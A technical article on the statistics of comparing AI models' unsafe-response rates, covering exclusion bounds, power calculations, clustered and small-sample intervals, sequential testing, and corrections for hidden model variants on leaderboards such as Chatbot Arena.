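Hiding the model's name may not be enough to blind the reviewers in the fifth step. The UK AI Security Institute found that one of its models wrote in emotional language and opened a long resignation message with "My dearest friend", while another usually wrote no commentary at all. Anybody who had read a few transcripts could recognise them. Reviewers can assess technical faults from error codes, time stamps and message counts without seeing the text. They can also decide whether a prompt is clearly harmful before any model has responded to it.

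When a reviewer has to read the text to decide whether to exclude a run, the testers can shuffle the passing and failing runs together and hide the judge's label. Reviewers can often tell from the text whether a response was unsafe, so the testers should also compare how often reviewers excluded safe and unsafe responses. If they excluded 2% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones, the testers should recheck the reasons for exclusion, even if each one seems sensible by itself.

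The institute acknowledges that it read transcripts manually without a strict protocol. It suggests that a better protocol would define how to sample transcripts, so that testers can put a statistical limit on how common a fault is. For example, if reviewers read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and find no case of a fault, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1% of the full set. The institute also recommends checking results by several methods and publishing the outcomes of those checks with the scores.

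Testers can report bounds on a model's unsafe-response rate as well as the rates with and without exclusions. If a test has n prompts, m of the model's responses are excluded, and x of the remaining responses are unsafe, the rate on the full set is between x/n and (x + m)/n. These bounds are suitable when responses to valid prompts are missing or unusable. A prompt that was never harmful is outside what the test is meant to measure, so testers should remove it from n for every model.

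Suppose models A and B are each tested on 400 prompts. Model A has 30 unsafe responses and eight exclusions, while model B has 44 unsafe responses and four exclusions. Depending on whether the missing responses would have been safe or unsafe, A's unsafe rate is between 7.5% and 9.5%, and B's is between 11% and 12%. A therefore had the lower rate in this test, by 1.5 to 4.5 points. If A had 20 exclusions instead of eight, its upper bound would be 12.5%, and the missing responses could reverse the ranking.

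## Planning the comparison and its statistical test

Testers who set their exclusion rules in advance can plan the rest of the comparison at the same time. If they do, they rarely need to fix it later. They can also calculate how small a difference the test could detect, and so decide whether it is worth running.

### What to settle before the first response

1. Name the estimand, for example the difference in average unsafe-response rate between models A and B, at the temperature users will get, over the population of prompts from which the list came.
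2. Give both models the same prompts, the same judge, and the same limits on length, tools and cost.
3. Fix the number of responses per prompt, k, and write out the list of sampling seeds.
4. Write down the analysis: the formula for the standard error, the groups of related prompts, the significance level, the exclusion rules, and any point at which the test may stop early.
5. Report every run.

Each combination of prompt and run should have its own seed. The usual formulas assume that luck on one prompt is independent of luck on the others, and Wang points out that this requires separate random draws for each prompt. If the program restarts from seed 1 at every prompt, all the prompts get the same random numbers, and one lucky seed can improve many responses at once.

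Medical researchers register such plans publicly before a trial begins. In AI testing, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing. For comparisons, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and using either one shared *harness* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) or a standard set chosen in advance. It also recommends reporting the number of attempts and retries. It does not call for a dated plan, and without one a reader can't tell whether the testers chose the analysis before or after they saw the results. Testers can address this by depositing a dated copy of their plan with an outside party. They can still run other analyses later, as long as they label them as unplanned.

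### The variance of a paired difference

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the statistical approach that most later work extends or criticises. The approach treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population and analyses the difference between two models prompt by prompt.

Let p_Ai be the probability that model A responds unsafely to prompt i, and p_Bi the same for model B. Each model responds k times to each prompt, and the testers subtract one model's share of unsafe responses from the other's. This difference varies for two reasons.

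- The true difference, p_Ai − p_Bi, varies from prompt to prompt. Its variance is Var_i(p_Ai − p_Bi).
- Each share is an average of k random responses. A single response has variance p(1−p), so the average of k has variance p(1−p)/k. The two models' errors are independent, so their variances add.

The average over n independently drawn prompts therefore has variance

[Var_i(p_Ai − p_Bi) + mean_i(p_Ai(1 − p_Ai) + p_Bi(1 − p_Bi))/k] / n.

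Suppose n = 400, the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the mean within-prompt variance is 0.06 for each model. With one response per prompt, the variance is (0.0225 + 0.12)/400, which gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. With five responses, it is (0.0225 + 0.024)/400, which gives 1.1 points. Without more prompts, the standard error can't fall below 0.15/√400, or 0.75 points, however many responses the testers collect. If the estimand covers only these 400 prompts, the 0.0225 term is omitted and this lower limit doesn't apply.

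Testing both models on the same prompts helps more when each prompt is run several times. If both models have unsafe-response rates near 10%, testing them on separate lists of 400 prompts would give a standard error of the difference of 2.1 points with one response per prompt (k = 1) and 1.4 points with five (k = 5). Sharing the prompts reduces the standard error by 11% at k = 1 and by 26% at k = 5.

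To estimate the standard error from real results, the testers calculate the 400 observed differences, take their standard deviation and divide it by √400. The result includes both sources of variation. A common mistake is to treat the 2,000 response pairs at k = 5 as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.84 points here instead of 1.08.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In an example from Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, its answer to each question is either always right or always wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single response is 1/4 in both cases, and at temperature zero repeated runs cannot reduce it.

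### How many prompts a 3-point difference needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Detecting a difference of 3 points therefore requires a standard error of 1.07 points. Writing V for the expression in square brackets above and δ for the difference, the number of prompts is

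n = 2.80² · V/δ².

The table applies this to the example.

| Responses per prompt (k) | Standard error with 400 prompts | Power with 400 prompts | Prompts needed for 80% power | Responses per model at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 points | 36% | 1,243 | 1,243 |
| 2 | 1.44 points | 55% | 720 | 1,440 |
| 5 | 1.08 points | 79% | 406 | 2,030 |
| 10 | 0.93 points | 90% | 301 | 3,010 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 points | 98% | 197 | – |

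A tester who runs each model once on 400 prompts will miss a real 3-point difference nearly two times out of three. Collecting five responses per prompt fixes this. But if suitable new prompts cost nothing, running 1,243 prompts once takes fewer responses than running 406 prompts five times. Repeating prompts is worthwhile when they are scarce, or when people have to write and check each one.

For a similar case, a 3-point difference between two models with no sampling variation, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed. This is too high because the paper uses 1/9 as the variance of the score differences. Two sets of scores with variance 1/12 and correlation 0.5 have differences with variance 1/12, which gives about 727 questions. The paper's advice that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since most tests do have sampling variation.

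The results depend heavily on the assumed variances. If the true differences had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.15, 400 prompts would give at most 67% power, however many times the models responded to each one. Testers can estimate both variances from earlier results or from a pilot with at least two responses per prompt. They should calculate the sampling variance for each prompt and average these values, rather than use the variance of the total score between runs. In an example from Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the one calculated question by question.

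Wang also gives an approximation that testers can use without a pilot. Across many pairs of models, the variance of the paired difference with one response per question was close to p(1−p), where p is a model's average score. If p is 10%, the standard error on 400 prompts is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 in the example. All of Wang's data came from tests that score whether answers are correct, so a safety tester would do better to run a pilot.

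The plan should also specify what a null result will mean. A developer who wants to show that a new model is not much less safe than the old one can't rely on "no significant difference", because a small test will nearly always give that result. The developer can instead set a margin, say 3 percentage points, and claim success only if the whole 95% interval for the increase in unsafe responses lies below it. If the models are in fact equally safe, 400 prompts with five responses each will support that claim 79% of the time.

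### Related prompts

Many safety tests contain groups of similar prompts, such as ten rewordings of one request. A model that handles one badly will probably handle the other nine badly too, so the ten prompts provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

A *clustered standard error* allows for this. Let d_i be the observed difference on prompt i and d̄ the average difference. The testers add up d_i − d̄ within each group, square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. When the differences in a group deviate from the average in the same direction, the deviations accumulate before the squaring, so the standard error is larger. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for single-model scores on real tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading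 test, it was only 10% larger.

For planning, survey statisticians multiply the variance by the *design effect*, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the 400 prompts are 40 requests with ten wordings each, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is then 2.8, so the standard error at k = 5 rises from 1.1 points to 1.8, and the power to detect 3 points falls from 79% to 38%. More responses per prompt would not remove the error that the wordings share, so the testers need a larger number of distinct requests.

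Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to generate mathematics problems affects the variation in a model's score. Over repeated draws, one model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second design, the ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the grouping by template, contained the target score only 51% of the time.

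Clustered methods are also unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tried the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups with replacement and measures how much the score varies. Its intervals contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with 40 programming tasks from two software projects. With tasks from a single project they never did, because resampling one project returns the same 40 tasks every time. Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. For average success rates, this raised coverage in the concentrated designs to between 93% and 98%. It worked less well for the rate of success on at least one of 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%, so testers shouldn't rely on it for worst-of-k rates.

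These results are for single scores. In a paired comparison, the testers need ρ for the differences between the two models' scores. This ρ may be smaller, because difficulty common to both models cancels out.

A tester who fixes how many prompts come from each topic, such as chemistry or fraud, has no reason to widen the interval for topic, but still has to allow for rewordings that share a template. When Qiu drew sets of mathematics problems, ordinary intervals contained the target 58% of the time if the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time if the mix was fixed.

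### Small tests and rare unsafe responses

The calculations so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many specialised tests are too small for this approximation. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and true scores spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The standard methods, including Miller's clustered standard errors, also missed the true value too often when questions came in groups or two models answered the same questions.

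The problem is more serious for rare failures. If a model gives no unsafe responses to 100 prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. For an observed rate p̂ and z = 1.96, it is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If a model gives no unsafe responses in 100, the 95% Wilson interval for its unsafe-response rate runs from 0 to 3.7%. With two in 400, the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 1.8%, whereas the usual normal-approximation interval starts below zero.

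Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The simple Bayesian version starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After x unsafe responses in n, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide, but the extra width can be useful when unsafe responses are rare. With 100 prompts and a true unsafe-response rate of 1%, the usual interval contains the true rate 63% of the time, the Wilson interval 92% and the Clopper–Pearson interval 98%. A tester who has to guarantee an upper limit on the unsafe rate should probably use Clopper–Pearson.

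To compare two models on a small shared list of prompts, Bowyer and colleagues fit a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between their results. If each model gives one response per prompt, a simpler option is the *sign test*, which counts only the prompts on which exactly one model was unsafe. If the models are equally safe, either model is equally likely to be the unsafe one on each of these prompts. If there are five such prompts and model B was unsafe on all of them, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.06. With six, it is 0.03, so the test needs at least six such prompts to reach significance at the 5% level.

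Choosing a different interval can't make up for having too few unsafe responses. If the true rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, 400 prompts will produce about two unsafe responses from one model and six from the other. Detecting this difference 80% of the time takes roughly 1,600 prompts, if the models rarely fail on the same prompts.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller mostly about sample size. They accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions, but decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. The paired formula should be accurate enough with 400 unrelated prompts and rates near 10%, but it isn't with 50 prompts or with rates near zero.

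### Matching sampling seeds across models

Two models can be compared using the same random numbers as well as the same prompts. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that draws one random number for every token in the vocabulary at each step. The method adds each number to the logarithm of the probability the model gives that token, then picks the token with the highest total. Because both models get the same random numbers, they will usually pick the same token if they assign similar probabilities.

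Suppose that on some prompt the first token determines whether a response is unsafe, with probability 10% for model A and 12% for model B. With separate random numbers, the difference between their results has a variance of about 0.196. With shared numbers, A's response is unsafe only when B's is too, so the results differ 2% of the time and the variance falls to about 0.020. The expected difference is 2 percentage points in both cases, because sharing random numbers doesn't change either model's probability of an unsafe response.

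The gain depends on how similar the models are. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same accuracy when comparing two small Llama models on computer-science questions, and up to 75% fewer for very similar models, such as compressed versions of one original. There was almost no gain for very different models. The method also assumes that both models use the same vocabulary of tokens, which rules out many comparisons between different companies' models.

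Matching reduces only the term divided by k in the variance formula. If the two models' sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, matching reduces that term as much as doubling k would. It suits a developer comparing two versions of a model, who gets the benefit without extra sampling. The gain is probably smaller for long responses and agents, because two runs no longer involve the same choices once they diverge.

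Matching random numbers across models can change the estimand when a judge picks the better of two responses. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models in which the third has the highest average win rate with separate random numbers, but the first has the highest with shared ones. Shared numbers produce more ties, which affect some models' win rates more than others. Matching doesn't change the estimand when testers score each response separately as safe or unsafe.

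### Adding runs until the difference is significant

Suppose two models are equally likely to respond unsafely to each prompt. A tester runs both on every prompt and tests the difference at the 5% level. If the difference isn't significant, the tester runs each model again and tests all the results together, stopping after at most five runs of each. This raises the chance of finding a significant difference from 5% to 14%. With up to ten runs the chance is 19%, and with no limit the tester will eventually find a significant difference.

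Stopping a test once the results favour model A is selection, even if the tester reports every run, because when the test ends depends on the results. A run that happens to favour model A ends the test, while a run that doesn't is diluted by the next one. The published difference is also too large on average, since the test stops early only when the difference is large. Stopping when a budget fixed in advance runs out doesn't cause this bias, because the stopping point doesn't depend on the results.

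A *sequential test* lets testers stop early by requiring stronger evidence. In a *group sequential* design, which medical trials often use, the testers fix the number of checks in advance. Under one common rule for five equally spaced checks, they stop when the difference exceeds 4.56 standard errors at the first check, 3.23 at the second, 2.63 at the third, 2.28 at the fourth and 2.04 at the last. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. If the test runs to the end, it needs about 3% more data than a fixed test with the same power.

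An *anytime-valid* test lets testers check the results as often as they like. It is usually built as a series of fair bets. The testers start with an imaginary capital of 1 and take the prompts in random order. If only model B is unsafe on a prompt, they multiply the capital by 1.5. If only A is unsafe, they halve it, and otherwise they leave it unchanged. When the models are equally safe, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The testers can therefore stop at 20 and claim at the 5% level that B is less safe. To test in both directions, they keep a second capital with the bets reversed and claim a difference only if one of the two reaches 40.

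This flexibility requires more evidence. With these bets, it takes ten disagreements in a row against B to reach 40, whereas a sign test with a fixed number of prompts needs six. The bets must also be on independent results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models read financial charts, therefore bets on whole episodes rather than the related questions within them. Similarly, a safety tester would place one bet for each group of reworded prompts.

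Several papers apply sequential methods to language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses tests based on betting, *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) extends the idea to rankings, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach. According to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), the savings in time and samples often outweigh the computation needed for the repeated checks. Early stopping saves most when one model is clearly less safe, while a test of two nearly equal models will usually run to its limit.

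### Paying for repeated agent runs

Repeating a test takes little compute when a chatbot refuses in one sentence, but an agent may work for hours on a single task. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens for 60,000 task attempts, or about 430,000 tokens per attempt. They calculate that if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two coding agents with 80% power takes nine runs of each agent on all 500 tasks. At their average token use per attempt, those runs would take about 3.8 billion tokens. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 36 runs of each agent and four times as many tokens.

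These figures leave out the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. If the true difference between the agents varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, the power of nine runs falls from 80% to about 54% for a claim about similar tasks in general. Returning to 80% by repetition alone would take about 76 runs of each agent, or more than 30 billion tokens. Adding tasks would take far fewer tokens, if suitable ones exist.

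The best balance depends on what a new task costs compared with running both agents on it once. For a fixed budget, the variance formula is smallest when

k = √[(within-task variance / variance of the true differences) × (cost of a new task / cost of one run of both agents)].

In the example, the variance ratio is 0.12/0.0225, or about 5.3. If building a task costs as much as running both agents on it, two or three runs per task are best. If it costs 20 times as much, about ten are best. Testers comparing average rates can also run the cheaper agent more often, because the formula works with a separate k for each agent.

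Shortening each run to save money changes the quantity being estimated. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test on simulated computer networks in which raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. A dangerous-capability test with short runs could therefore measure an agent's success rate precisely and still greatly understate what a patient attacker could do with it. For such a test, a few full-length runs on many tasks are more useful than many short ones.

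## Correcting for a search that has already happened

A plan helps only if the testers make one before they start. Often the search is over before anyone considers its effect. For example, a developer has already trained ten variants and picked the safest, or a leaderboard shows one score from a company that may have tested dozens. The remedy depends mainly on whether anyone recorded all the tries.

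### When every try is on record

Suppose a developer has trained ten variants of a model and run them and a rival model on the same 400 prompts, with five responses per prompt. As in the earlier example, the difference between any variant and the rival has a standard error of 1.08 percentage points. The developer wants to claim that its best variant is safer than the rival. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors, or 1.8 points.

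That threshold is right for a single variant. If none of the ten variants is safer than the rival and the ten tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer has to run each test at a significance level of about 0.51%, which raises the threshold to 2.57 standard errors, or 2.8 points.

The Bonferroni correction gives almost the same threshold by dividing the 5% by ten. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so ten tests at 0.5% each produce a false claim at most 5% of the time. This is true no matter how the tests depend on one another. But correlated variants often pass together, and the sum then counts the same outcome more than once. The true error rate is therefore below 5%, and the developer has to show a larger lead than a 5% error rate requires.

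The tests in this example are correlated because the developer compares every variant with the same rival. If the rival does badly on these prompts, all ten variants look good. With a correlation of 0.5 between the ten differences, the chance of a false claim at the uncorrected threshold is about 25% instead of 40%. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) gives the thresholds that keep this chance at exactly 5%. The table lists them in standard errors, for variants whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's.

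| Variants tried | Bonferroni | Variants uncorrelated | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 10 | 2.576 | 2.568 | 2.448 | 2.322 | 2.077 |
| 27 | 2.902 | 2.895 | 2.725 | 2.547 | 2.215 |
| 100 | 3.291 | 3.283 | 3.047 | 2.806 | 2.370 |

If ten variants have a correlation of 0.9, Bonferroni's real error rate is only about 1.5%. A developer who has all the results can avoid this excess strictness by estimating the threshold from the data. The developer draws 400 prompts with replacement from the original 400, recalculates all ten differences, and measures how far each has moved from its original value, in standard errors. The developer records the largest of these ten distances and repeats the process thousands of times. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the recorded distances. Statisticians call this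 a *max-t* method, and Yang and Chen suggest it for leaderboard operators who can see every candidate.

A stricter threshold doesn't correct the published lead, which still tends to be too large. But if the best variant leads by 4 points, the developer can give a trustworthy lower limit on its true lead by subtracting 2.58 standard errors, which leaves 1.2 points. Subtracting the usual 1.64 standard errors would leave 2.2. Yang and Chen also describe Zrnic and Fithian's *zoom correction*, a refinement that corrects only for candidates close enough to the top to have won, so a winner that is far ahead needs hardly any correction.

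The developer could instead retest the winner and the rival on fresh prompts. As with a separate test set, the new estimate is unbiased and the ordinary threshold applies. Suppose one variant really is 3 points safer than the rival. On the original 400 prompts, the developer detects this 58% of the time with Bonferroni and 68% of the time with a max-t threshold of 2.32. A retest on 400 fresh prompts detects it 87% of the time, if the developer picked the right variant. Without new prompts, the developer could have used 200 of the original prompts to choose the variant and the other 200 to confirm it, but this detects the difference at most 63% of the time, which is less than with the max-t threshold. The developer has to publish the retest whatever it shows, since repeating it until it succeeds would be another search.

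Whichever remedy the developer chooses, it should publish all ten scores. Readers can then apply their own correction and see whether the winning score is clearly better than the rest or close to several others.

### When each try depends on the last

These corrections assume that the developer listed the variants without looking at the test results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that people rarely work this way. A developer might notice that one variant did badly on fraud prompts, train the next one on more examples of refusing fraud, and test it on the same prompts.

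When a developer uses all the results so far to decide what to train next, the number of variants tested understates the size of the search. Suppose each test gives only a pass or a fail. There is one possible first variant, two possible second ones, four possible third ones, and so on. Ten tests can therefore lead to any of 1,023 variants, although the developer trains only ten. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,023 would raise the threshold to 3.9 standard errors. If the developer sees exact scores, the number of possible variants is far larger.

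Dwork and colleagues generalise this counting argument. The less the answers reveal about the test prompts, the less a developer can *overfit* to them, which means tuning a model to the peculiarities of those prompts instead of making it safer in general. In their *reusable holdout* method, the developer can freely use one set of prompts, while somebody else keeps a second set from the same source, the holdout. For each variant, a program called Thresholdout takes the following steps.

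1. It receives the variant's unsafe-response rate on the developer's own prompts.
2. It calculates the rate on the holdout and compares the two.
3. If they are close, it tells the developer only that they are close.
4. If they are not, it returns a rate with random noise added.

A developer whose own results are reliable learns almost nothing about the holdout and can keep using it. According to Dwork and colleagues, the number of variants the program can check grows exponentially with the number of holdout items, provided that the number of mismatches grows no faster than the square of the number of items. The proof relies on differential privacy, which the noise provides by limiting how much any single item can affect the program's answers.

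A second procedure, SparseValidate, adds no noise but answers only yes or no. If a developer asks 100 questions and at most two of the answers are "no", there are 5,051 possible sequences of answers instead of about 10³⁰. The developer can therefore follow far fewer paths, so the correction needed is much smaller.

These procedures give the developer vague answers, require an independent party to keep the prompts, and lose their guarantee after too many mismatches. The growth rates also don't show how many mismatches a holdout of 400 prompts allows at a useful precision. Noise with a standard deviation of one point would be about as large as the standard error in the earlier example, so small safety tests would probably gain little.

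Thresholdout's guarantee also requires both sets of prompts to be independent samples from the same population. Many safety tests deliberately use attacks the developer has not seen. The unsafe-response rate on such a test would usually differ from the rate on the developer's own prompts even without overfitting, and Thresholdout would count every difference as a mismatch. A reusable holdout seems better suited to a developer's internal tests during training than to a final test against new attacks.

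### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Readers of a leaderboard often don't know whether a search took place. To find out how common private testing was on Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 of its battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for models that process images. They attributed ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

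They then simulated the gain from publishing only the best variant. When true scores averaged 1,200 points, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above that average. A 50-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 57% of votes between the two. A summary in the same paper still gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which doesn't match the text or the appendix.

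Two identical copies of a Cohere model submitted to the Arena scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the original simulation, which showed a gain of more than 100 points, drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread instead of simulating votes. LMArena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The response adds that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation conflates real differences between variants with chance.

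Singh and colleagues and LMArena nearly agree on the bias when the variants are identical. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate a standard error (σ) of 6.3 points for 3,000 votes and a bias of 17.7 points for the best of K = 50 variants. Their formula, σ√(2 ln K), overstates the expected maximum at this K. It multiplies σ by 2.80, but the exact factor is 2.25, which gives a bias of 14 points, close to LMArena's figure of 11.

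Most of the remaining gap is about what counts as bias. The appendix also considers 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With the exact factor, the winner's published score averages about 47 points above the mean of all 50 variants. About 43 of those points come from the winner being better, and only about 4 come from luck. LMArena is therefore right that the winner's score is fairly accurate, and Singh and colleagues are also right that a company with 50 tries has a large advantage over an equally capable one with a single try. A developer who picks from ten training seeds has the same kind of advantage. Singh and colleagues add that nothing guarantees the version on the leaderboard is the one the public can use. If the public gets a different version, users may not get the 43 points of real improvement.

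LMArena's reply to the experiment with identical copies is less convincing. LMArena is right that the gap is ordinary chance, since the two confidence intervals overlap, but selection bias comes from keeping the luckier of two such results. With intervals of about ±21 points, the higher of two identical copies would average about 6 points too high.

If a company tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena plans to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model has collected 2,000 fresh votes. A score based only on the fresh votes would have no selection bias, but if LMArena pools them with 3,000 old votes, three fifths of the bias remains, or nearly 7 of LMArena's 11 points. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time.

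### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Without a record of the private tests, nobody outside the company knows K, so no single correction is right. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden variants it would take for a published lead to stop counting as evidence. They compare this to Rosenthal's 1979 "file-drawer number", the number of unpublished null results needed to overturn a published finding.

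In their model, a company privately scores K variants and submits the best. Its published lead over a fixed rival is

M = max(S₁, …, S_K) − S_rival,

where S is a measured score and higher is better. The null hypothesis is that no variant is truly better than the rival. This leaves open how good the variants are, so the test has to be valid in the worst case, which statisticians call the *least favourable null*. Here it is the case in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. A variant that is truly worse has less chance of producing a high maximum, and one that is truly better would make the null hypothesis false.

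Dividing each variant's lead by its standard error gives K standard normal variables, assuming that all the scores have equal variance. Let ρ_w be the correlation between the scores of any two variants, and ρ_b the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. Any two leads then have the correlation

r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w)/(2(1 − ρ_b)).

Each lead can be written as √r·H + √(1−r)·ε, where H is a random part that all the leads share and ε is a part unique to one variant. If H were known, the leads would be independent, and the chance that a single lead stays below z would be Φ((z − √r·H)/√(1−r)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all K stay below z is the Kth power of this. Averaging over H gives the one-factor formula

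P(largest lead > z) = E_H[1 − Φ((z − √r·H)/√(1−r))^K].

When r = 0, this is the ordinary correction for independent tests. When r = 1, all the variants have the same score, so K makes no difference.

To draw the *sensitivity curve*, an auditor assumes a minimum correlation between variants, finds the largest K for which this probability is at most 5%, and repeats the calculation for other correlations. Suppose a developer reports that its model is 3 points safer than a rival, with a standard error of 1.08 points, so z = 2.78. According to the table of thresholds, this z is too low if the developer picked from 27 uncorrelated variants, but high enough if it picked from 27 variants with a correlation of at least 0.5, or from 100 with a correlation of at least 0.9.

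The Bonferroni correction gives a simpler version that needs no assumption about correlation. Dividing 0.05 by the one-sided p-value gives the number of hidden tries the claim can withstand. For z = 2.78, the p-value is 0.0027, so the claim can withstand 18 tries.

The assumed correlation has to be the minimum over all pairs of variants, not the average. If a company tested many near-copies and one very different variant, the average correlation would be high, but the different variant would still have given it another real chance of a lucky score.

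A lead that passes the test shows that at least one hidden variant is better than the rival, but that variant may not be the one the company submitted. With the same threshold, the overall chance of endorsing a submitted model that is no better than the rival is at most 5%, if the standard error is known exactly.

Yang and Chen checked the formula on 12 families of public models for which they had every member's results. They pretended to see only the winner and repeated the selection 100,000 times on resampled items. The formula was conservative for all 12. It failed in one of 18 further settings, where the variants' scores had different variances, and an extended version fixed this.

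### An audit of a public leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied the curve to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 395 models by their average score on six capability benchmarks with 28,659 items in total. They compared each model with the nearest lower-ranked model from another provider. Even without any correction for selection, 391 of the 394 resulting leads fell short of the usual threshold of 1.64 standard errors. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

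A model near the top of a crowded leaderboard may well be clearly better than one near the bottom, but neighbours are by construction the models with the closest scores. For nearly all neighbouring pairs, the test was too small to separate the two models, so the hidden number of variants doesn't matter.

The table shows the three leads that passed the ordinary test and two from a later version of the leaderboard. It assumes 27 hidden variants, the number Meta tested on the Arena, with a minimum correlation of 0.56.

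| Leaderboard version and rank | Lead in standard errors | Enough without correction? | Enough with Bonferroni? | Enough by the one-factor formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 1st | 2.61 | Yes | No | No |
| First version, 2nd | 3.26 | Yes | Yes | Formula does not apply |
| First version, 3rd | 1.81 | Yes | No | No |
| Later version, 1st | 2.44 | Yes | No | No |
| Later version, 4th | 3.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

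The formula doesn't apply to the second-ranked model, but the Bonferroni correction still does. The model's score has a correlation of 0.87 with its rival's. If the correlation between hidden variants were only 0.56, their leads over the rival would be negatively correlated. The formula can't represent that because it attributes any correlation between leads to a random part they share.

Only the first-ranked model's result depends on K within a realistic range. Its lead is large enough if the company tried up to 13 variants with a minimum correlation of 0.42, or up to 17 with 0.56. With 27 variants, the minimum correlation would have to be 0.69. Yang and Chen then allowed for uncertainty in the standard error and the correlation with the rival, which are both estimated from the winner's results. This raised the required minimum to 0.85, which is higher than any correlation they measured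 on comparable scores in public model families. Models in a private family could be more alike, so the claim remains undecided.

Each variant on Chatbot Arena gets different votes, and Yang and Chen estimated that the variants' scores are roughly uncorrelated. Arena scores therefore need nearly the full correction for each hidden variant. Meta's experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but its lead of 1.0 standard error was too small to be statistically significant even without a correction.

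### Matching the correlation to the score

An auditor who measures the correlation between variants on a different score from the one the leaderboard uses can get the wrong threshold. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 items and GSM8K with 1,319. The median correlation between variants was about 0.90 when they pooled all the items, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmarks with equal weight, as the leaderboard does.

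The difference arises because the two benchmarks contribute unequally to chance variation in the score. GSM8K had under 9% of the items, which made its score much noisier than MMLU's, and it contributed 91% of the variance of the combined score. The variants had a correlation of only 0.40 on GSM8K, compared with 0.94 on MMLU, which dominates the pooled figure because it has most of the items.

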